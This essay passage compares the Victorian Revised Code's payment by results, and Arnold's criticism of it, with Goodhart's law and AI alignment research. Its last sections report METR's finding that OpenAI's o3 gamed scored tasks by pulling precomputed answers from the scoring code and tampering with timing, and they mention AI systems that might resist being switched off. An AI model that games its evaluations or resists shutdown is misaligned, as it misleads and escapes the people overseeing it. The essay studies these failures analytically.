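Lowe had able supporters. Frederick Temple, the headmaster of Rugby, wrote to *The Times* in March 1862 that the higher subjects in these schools were thin and useless because the children lacked grounding in the lower ones. He argued that driving teachers back to the basics would improve everything else. Temple knew the schools, and Arnold named him as an example of what an able inspector could do under the old system.

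Lowe had also promised that the new system would be cheap if it was not efficient, and for a time it was cheap. Rapple, citing Sylvester's 1974 study of Lowe, reports that the grant fell from £813,441 in 1861 to £636,806 in 1865, a drop of more than a fifth, while attendance rose every year. The grant began to grow again later in the decade.

Some inspectors thought that the children had gained as well. They reported that teachers were taking trouble with the junior classes and with slower pupils they used to ignore, and that children did basic sums more accurately. The incentives explain these gains as well as they explain the complaints, because a slow child was now worth teaching if he or she had a chance of passing. Another inspector, Bowstead, allowed in 1866 that the three Rs might have improved in schools that had once taught a wider range of subjects, but he was sure these schools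 had lost more than they gained.

Some later historians have been kinder to the Code than Arnold was. Sylvester argues that one should judge it by the conditions of its time, and that it did not deserve condemnation on all sides. John Hurt (1971) doubts that officials could have solved their administrative problems without some objective test. He adds that the state, by paying for secular subjects, prepared the way for breaking the religious societies' monopoly in 1870. That may be right, but it defends the Code as an instrument of government and does not establish whether children learned to read. Rapple is not persuaded and calls the system "bad, frequently horrendously so".

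Neither side has compared how well similar children read from an unseen book before and after 1862, which is the evidence that would settle the matter. The disagreement rests largely on what inspectors remembered and how far one trusts them. Arnold wrote in 1869 that to say elementary teaching had improved, one ought to have known the same district well for five or six years before the change as well as after it. He had served long enough, but the department had redrawn his district more than once.

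Lowe had also changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much harm the examination did by itself. By Arnold's figures, the schools had one apprentice teacher for every 36 pupils in 1861 and one for every 54 in 1866. He blamed this decline on the end of direct state payments to teachers and apprentices, and thought it had done much to make the schools lifeless. That might have happened even if no money had depended on the test. But the wording of the reading test, rather than the loss of apprentices, explains why children spent a year on one book.

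### How the system ended

The department kept amending the Code for more than twenty years. In 1875 it added grants for whole classes that did well in subjects such as grammar, geography and needlework. In 1882 it introduced a merit grant, because critics complained that schools aimed only at the minimum. An inspector later told another royal commission, the Cross Commission, that the merit grant rewarded rich schools and punished small poor ones.

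The Cross Commission reported in 1888, after Arnold had retired. It had heard much evidence against payment by results, and in 1890 the department replaced the separate payments for reading, writing and arithmetic with a single grant of 14s or 12s 6d, leaving the inspector to decide which. He now had to examine only a third of the children individually. From 1895 good schools could have occasional unannounced visits instead of the yearly examination, and by 1897 the system had ended.

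These last changes gave inspectors back much of the freedom Arnold had asked for. A teacher who does not know when the inspector is coming, or which children he will examine, has less to gain from drilling them for the examination.

### Muller, Collini and the purpose of measurement

According to a Porchlight Books review of *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), the American historian Jerry Muller traces the modern practice of tying public money to measured performance back to Lowe's scheme, and presents Arnold as a prominent early critic who doubted that it would improve the worst schools, where the poorest children were.

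Muller calls the habit "metric fixation". People with this fixation keep believing, despite the bad effects, that numbers can replace experienced judgment, that publishing the numbers keeps institutions honest, and that rewards and penalties are the best way to motivate the people who work in them. His modern examples often closely resemble the Victorian ones. Under the No Child Left Behind programme in the United States, teachers neglected whatever the maths and English tests left out, and some schools raised their averages by reclassifying weak pupils as disabled. He also describes how organisations respond to each new trick with more rules, as Lowe's successors did.

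Muller's account fits Arnold's way of thinking because it attributes the problem to a mistaken belief about what measurement can do. Stefan Collini, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books in November 2018, thinks this is too easy on the people doing the measuring. He doesn't discuss Arnold or Lowe, but he argues that metrics are only a means, so we have to ask who is using them on whom, and that they often belong to "systematic attempts by one group of people to control the behaviour of others". Managers set targets for doctors and teachers in the name of accountability, without fully understanding their work.

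Lowe's Code gives Collini's objection some support. Lowe openly planned to staff poorer country schools with "teachers of an inferior class", and he relied on the examination to keep their teaching up to standard. Teachers lost their direct tie to the state and the promise of a pension, and their average pay fell from £96 in 1861 to £87 in 1866, though it recovered by the end of the decade. Arnold noticed this treatment of teachers too, and wrote in 1867 that the government had told the schoolmaster he "greatly overrated his importance". But the Newcastle commissioners seem to have sincerely believed that children were leaving school unable to read, and that a money motive would help. Arnold's reports answered them by showing that a child could earn the grant without being able to read. A minister who mainly wanted to spend less and control teachers more tightly could have accepted those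 reports in full and still left the Code as it was.

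## Lost purposes, Goodhart's law and AI systems

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers want, worry a great deal about means replacing ends. None of them is known to cite Arnold, so any likeness between their arguments and his is a parallel rather than a sign of influence. Two recent essayists looked for predecessors and found later ones, though Arnold would have served either of them well. Conor McGlynn, in Compact's *AI and the Myth of the Machine* (2026), turns to Lewis Mumford, a twentieth-century critic who thought people had stopped valuing technology for what it did for them and now treated efficiency as an end in itself. Phil Tinline, in The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization*, turns to Karl Popper, Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno for earlier attacks on plans to perfect society.

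The modern writers help with reading Arnold mainly because they separate failures that he ran together.

### Forgetting what an activity was for

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, discusses activities that outlive their reasons in *Lost Purposes* (2007). He imagines driving to the supermarket for chocolate, which requires opening the car door, which requires keys. If the supermarket has no chocolate, you do not stand in the car park opening and slamming the door. Yudkowsky says he rarely notices people losing track of plans they made themselves.

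Yudkowsky thinks purposes get lost when different people carry out the steps towards a goal. Organisations can only pay for what they can measure now. In his example, they pay somebody to open car doors, and that person has no reason to care whether anyone gets any chocolate. His main example is American schooling under the No Child Left Behind Act. Politicians have to look busy before the next election, officials need progress that shows within a year, and committees compare textbooks by the number of subjects they cover. None of these people has to sit in the classroom, so his cure is to "Make the politicians go to school."

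This explains payment by results better than Arnold's talk of faith. Everyone between the House of Commons and the schoolroom could do what he was paid for, and the children could still leave unable to read. But Yudkowsky is probably too generous to individuals, who can also lose sight of their purposes. A shopper who wants chocolate will still want it throughout a half-hour trip to the supermarket, but a man who goes into business to give his family a comfortable life may need thirty years, and by the end he may care more about the business. Mill's account of how people come to love money describes this kind of change, which can happen without an organisation.

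Yudkowsky allows that a person can lose his purpose in a swordfight if someone else taught him to fight, because he may know how to parry without knowing why. This resembles Arnold's history of the Nonconformists, who inherited a demand from people who once had practical reasons for it.

### Taking a measure for a value

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a couple on holiday in Europe who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, and would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The number was just clearer than the other things they cared about. He calls this value capture, which happens when someone whose values are rich or still forming encounters a simplified version of them, often a number supplied by an institution, and decides by that version instead.

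Nguyen's longest example is the ranking of American law schools by *US News and World Report*, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, schools pursued different missions, such as academic research or service to poor communities nearby. Afterwards most gave up these missions, because schools that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants. A dean could go along with this without changing his mind about what a law school is for, much like the Victorian schoolmaster with his one reading book. Many applicants, however, were more like the people who boasted about coal. They came to care about the rankings themselves and stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education.

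People captured by a metric can pursue it without being rewarded. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its compilers issued it with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and competed for places, although nothing concrete depended on their rank.

Nguyen also describes people who keep their old values only in what they say. An academic may say he cares about truth and understanding, but judge his articles by their citation counts and write more of the kind that scores well. Nguyen calls this application capture. It is the closest modern match for Arnold's complaint about people who agree "as a matter of words" that wealth is machinery but do not feel that it is.

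Using a number does not have to end this way. Someone can count steps for a few months, then ask whether he feels better, and change or drop the target if he does not. In Garnett's reading, Arnold wanted people to ask in much the same way whether the machinery of their institutions "activated or inhibited" the values it ought to serve. Arnold and Nguyen differ more over where better values should come from. Nguyen objects to ready-made values because nobody has fitted them to the person who adopts them. The same objection applies to Arnold's plan to get "the raw person" to like what is really beautiful, unless that person may alter what he learns.

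### When a measure stops working

The couple's Fitbits counted their steps as accurately as ever, whereas Goodhart's law applies to measures that get worse as people rely on them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four variants.

- **Regressional:** an employer who hires the candidate with the highest test score has probably hired someone lucky as well as able, since every score is partly chance.
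- **Extremal:** a measure works over the usual range and fails beyond it, as a wind gauge does in a gale stronger than its makers planned for.
- **Causal:** somebody acts on the measure in a way that breaks its connection with the goal, as a teacher does by simply writing in higher marks.
- **Adversarial:** other people exploit the measure for purposes of their own. In the standard story, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them, though this may never have happened.

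Lowe's examination failed mainly in the adversarial way, because the teachers had their own reasons for wanting passes.

Arnold's charge that the English valued machinery "in and for itself" covers value capture and many lost purposes. His other charge, that they trusted in machinery far too weak for its end, is harder to match. Goodhart's law describes a fairly good instrument that gets worse with use. The vote may be a poor instrument for making people wise, but widespread reliance on it does not make it worse. The extremal variant of Goodhart's law is the closest match. More wealth may do a great deal for a poor country and very little for a rich one, and Arnold seems to have thought something like this when he called the rush for wealth necessary for a time.

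### What a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, gives a mathematical version of the problem. It describes the world by a list of features, each with a lowest possible level. True value rises with every feature. The proxy leaves out some features but rises with each one it includes. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point, having more of one feature means having less of another.

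Anyone who pushes the proxy to its maximum therefore ends up with every omitted feature at its lowest level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, they could reduce it, use the saved resources on a feature that the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

Suppose a student divides 100 hours between two pursuits, spending a hours on one and b hours on the other. The true value of his time is √a + √b, so each extra hour on a pursuit is worth less than the one before, but the proxy measures only a.

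| a (the proxy) | b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Until a reaches 50, the proxy is a good guide, since a higher score goes with a better life. After that, a higher score goes with a worse life, but the decline is slow at first. The student loses only 0.7 between 50 and 80, then 3.4 over the last twenty hours, including almost 1 in the final hour. Anyone who judged the proxy by its record up to 80 would think it nearly harmless.

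Researchers have seen the same rise and fall in trained systems. Leo Gao and colleagues (2023) trained language models to score well on a simplified reward model, a proxy for the judge whose scores they actually wanted to raise. The judge's scores rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's scores kept rising.

The student who spends all his time on *a* is a fair example of the "over-development of any one power" that Arnold warned against. The example fits his complaint about the Nonconformists better than his complaint about coal, because he did not think coal was any part of perfection.

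But this result depends largely on the square roots. If true value were a + b, every way of dividing the hours would be worth 100, and if it were 2a + b, the student would do best by giving up b altogether. So the arithmetic shows how much value one-sidedness loses if Arnold is right that human powers need one another, but it gives no reason to think he is right. Sidgwick, who thought that a life might have to be lopsided to do the most good, could have accepted the arithmetic and chosen a different formula for true value.

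### How often proxies do harm

Neglecting some features is not always harmful overall, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition called Compactness. Roughly, it means that, within the available resources, gains in other features cannot keep true value up while one feature falls without limit. They then prove that pursuing any proxy will push true value below any given level, provided that some omitted feature has a low enough minimum.

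In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the minimum may not be that low. Suppose the student begins by spending 9 hours on each pursuit and wasting the rest, which gives him a true value of 6. If he then puts all 100 hours into a, he ends with 10, which is better than where he started, though not the best he could have done. The condition is too strong because it excludes every case in which true value has a lower limit, and proxies do harm in those cases too. The student's true value, for example, never falls below zero, but he still loses by overdoing a.

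Neth offers two replacement conditions. Under Minimal Balance, the best attainable state always includes more than the minimum of at least one thing that the proxy leaves out, so anyone who maximises the proxy must miss that state. Actual Balance holds when some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every attainable state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than the current one. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they began. The student who starts at 20 and 80 meets this condition, but the one who starts at 9 and 9 does not. Part of the dispute over Lowe's Code was about this kind of loss, which was possible for a school that had been teaching history well but not for one that had been teaching nothing.

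Neth describes the idea behind these conditions as a "well-rounded world". They are much weaker than Arnold's harmony, which requires all human powers to grow together. Minimal Balance requires only that something outside the proxy be worth keeping.

There is also a good argument that rough proxies often suffice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that an agent pursuing a proxy can trade any feature for any other, within its resources. In practice, many of the things people care about occur together, and getting one without the rest takes skill. A tutor who wants only high marks for a pupil will usually have to teach the subject, unless the tutor can get the exam paper in advance. The more of these things a proxy includes, the harder it is to raise the proxy without raising the rest.

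A more capable AI system can find more ways to score well on a proxy without achieving the goal behind it, so a proxy that was safe with last year's system may fail with this year's. But the same progress may also help people teach AI systems what they want, and it is hard to say in advance whether this teaching or the systems' ability to exploit proxies will improve faster.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that developers can never fully specify what they intend, and that training never yields a system that perfectly meets even the objective they do specify. Because nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation will turn these gaps into serious harm, they want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Their premises are hard to dispute, but the same gaps exist in every useful system, so the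 premises alone do not show that this point is near. The case for a limit depends on how bad it would be to pass that point by accident, and they think the result could be an irreversible loss of control.

Neth suggests pursuing the best available proxy and stopping when things start to get worse. This requires someone who can tell whether things are improving, as Arnold thought an inspector could by spending a morning in a school, but it doesn't require an exact measure of true value. People must also still be able to stop. Neth thinks this condition is plausible in public policy but may fail with AI systems that resist being switched off.

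### Keys and chests

Maier and his co-authors distinguish a badly written objective from a failure to learn a good one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, shows that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers reward the right one. The researchers trained agents by trial and error in computer-generated mazes that contained keys and locked chests. An agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each opening used up a key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped an agent earn more reward.

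The researchers then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents kept collecting keys they could never use, which earned nothing and delayed them in opening the chests. They still navigated competently, but they behaved as if their goal were to collect keys.

These agents are more like the Victorians who praised large families by quoting a psalm from half-empty Jerusalem than like Mill's miser. Both kept following a rule that suited scarcity after scarcity had given way to plenty. The Victorians could have looked up the history, but nothing in the agents' training had separated the value of a key from the value of a chest. The agents may also not have had a goal at all, since a simple habit of heading for the nearest key would produce much the same behaviour.

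Later researchers found the problem outside mazes. In *Goal Misgeneralisation* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues gave a language model example conversations in which an assistant asks for the values of unknown letters before working out a sum. When a sum had no unknowns, the model still produced a needless question before the answer.

Researchers have made some progress on prevention. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in small artificial worlds, concentrating on the levels where an agent's score fell furthest below what it could have been. Those levels tend to reveal when an agent has learned the wrong goal. These agents were less likely to learn the wrong goal than those trained on random levels, although the method did not always work. It also requires designers to start with the right reward, so that they can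 tell when an agent has fallen short.

### Gaming the score

Unlike the agents in the mazes, which had no way of knowing that anyone wanted chests, modern language models can usually say what their users want, but some cheat anyway. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). METR gave models automatically scored programming and research tasks and looked for attempts in which a model raised its score without doing what the task was meant to test.

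OpenAI's o3, then one of the most capable models, did this in 0.7 per cent of its attempts at a broad set of software tasks and in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a smaller set of machine-learning research tasks. METR thought the difference probably arose because o3 could see how the scoring worked in the research tasks. One research task called for a program that would do a calculation as fast as possible. o3 wrote a program that searched the scoring software for the correct answer, which the software had already calculated, and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing.

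METR then asked o3 whether this sort of solution matched the user's intentions, and its answer was no in all ten trials. So better instructions about what the user wanted might not have helped. Arnold had the same difficulty with readers who already agreed that wealth was only a means.

The comparison is limited because Arnold attributed the gap between what people said and what they did to a failure to perceive and feel, and METR's results have no bearing on whether o3 feels anything. The model's answers are also weak evidence of what guided it during the task. Developers train models both to give acceptable answers to questions about cheating and to get high scores on tasks like these, and a model could learn to do each without either affecting the other.

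o3 also differs somewhat from the schoolmaster who drilled his pupils in a single book. He wanted the grant and would presumably have stopped drilling them once the grant ended. METR tested o3 after it had been trained, so the scores could not change that training. Its cheating looks more like a habit that continued after the rewards that formed it had stopped.
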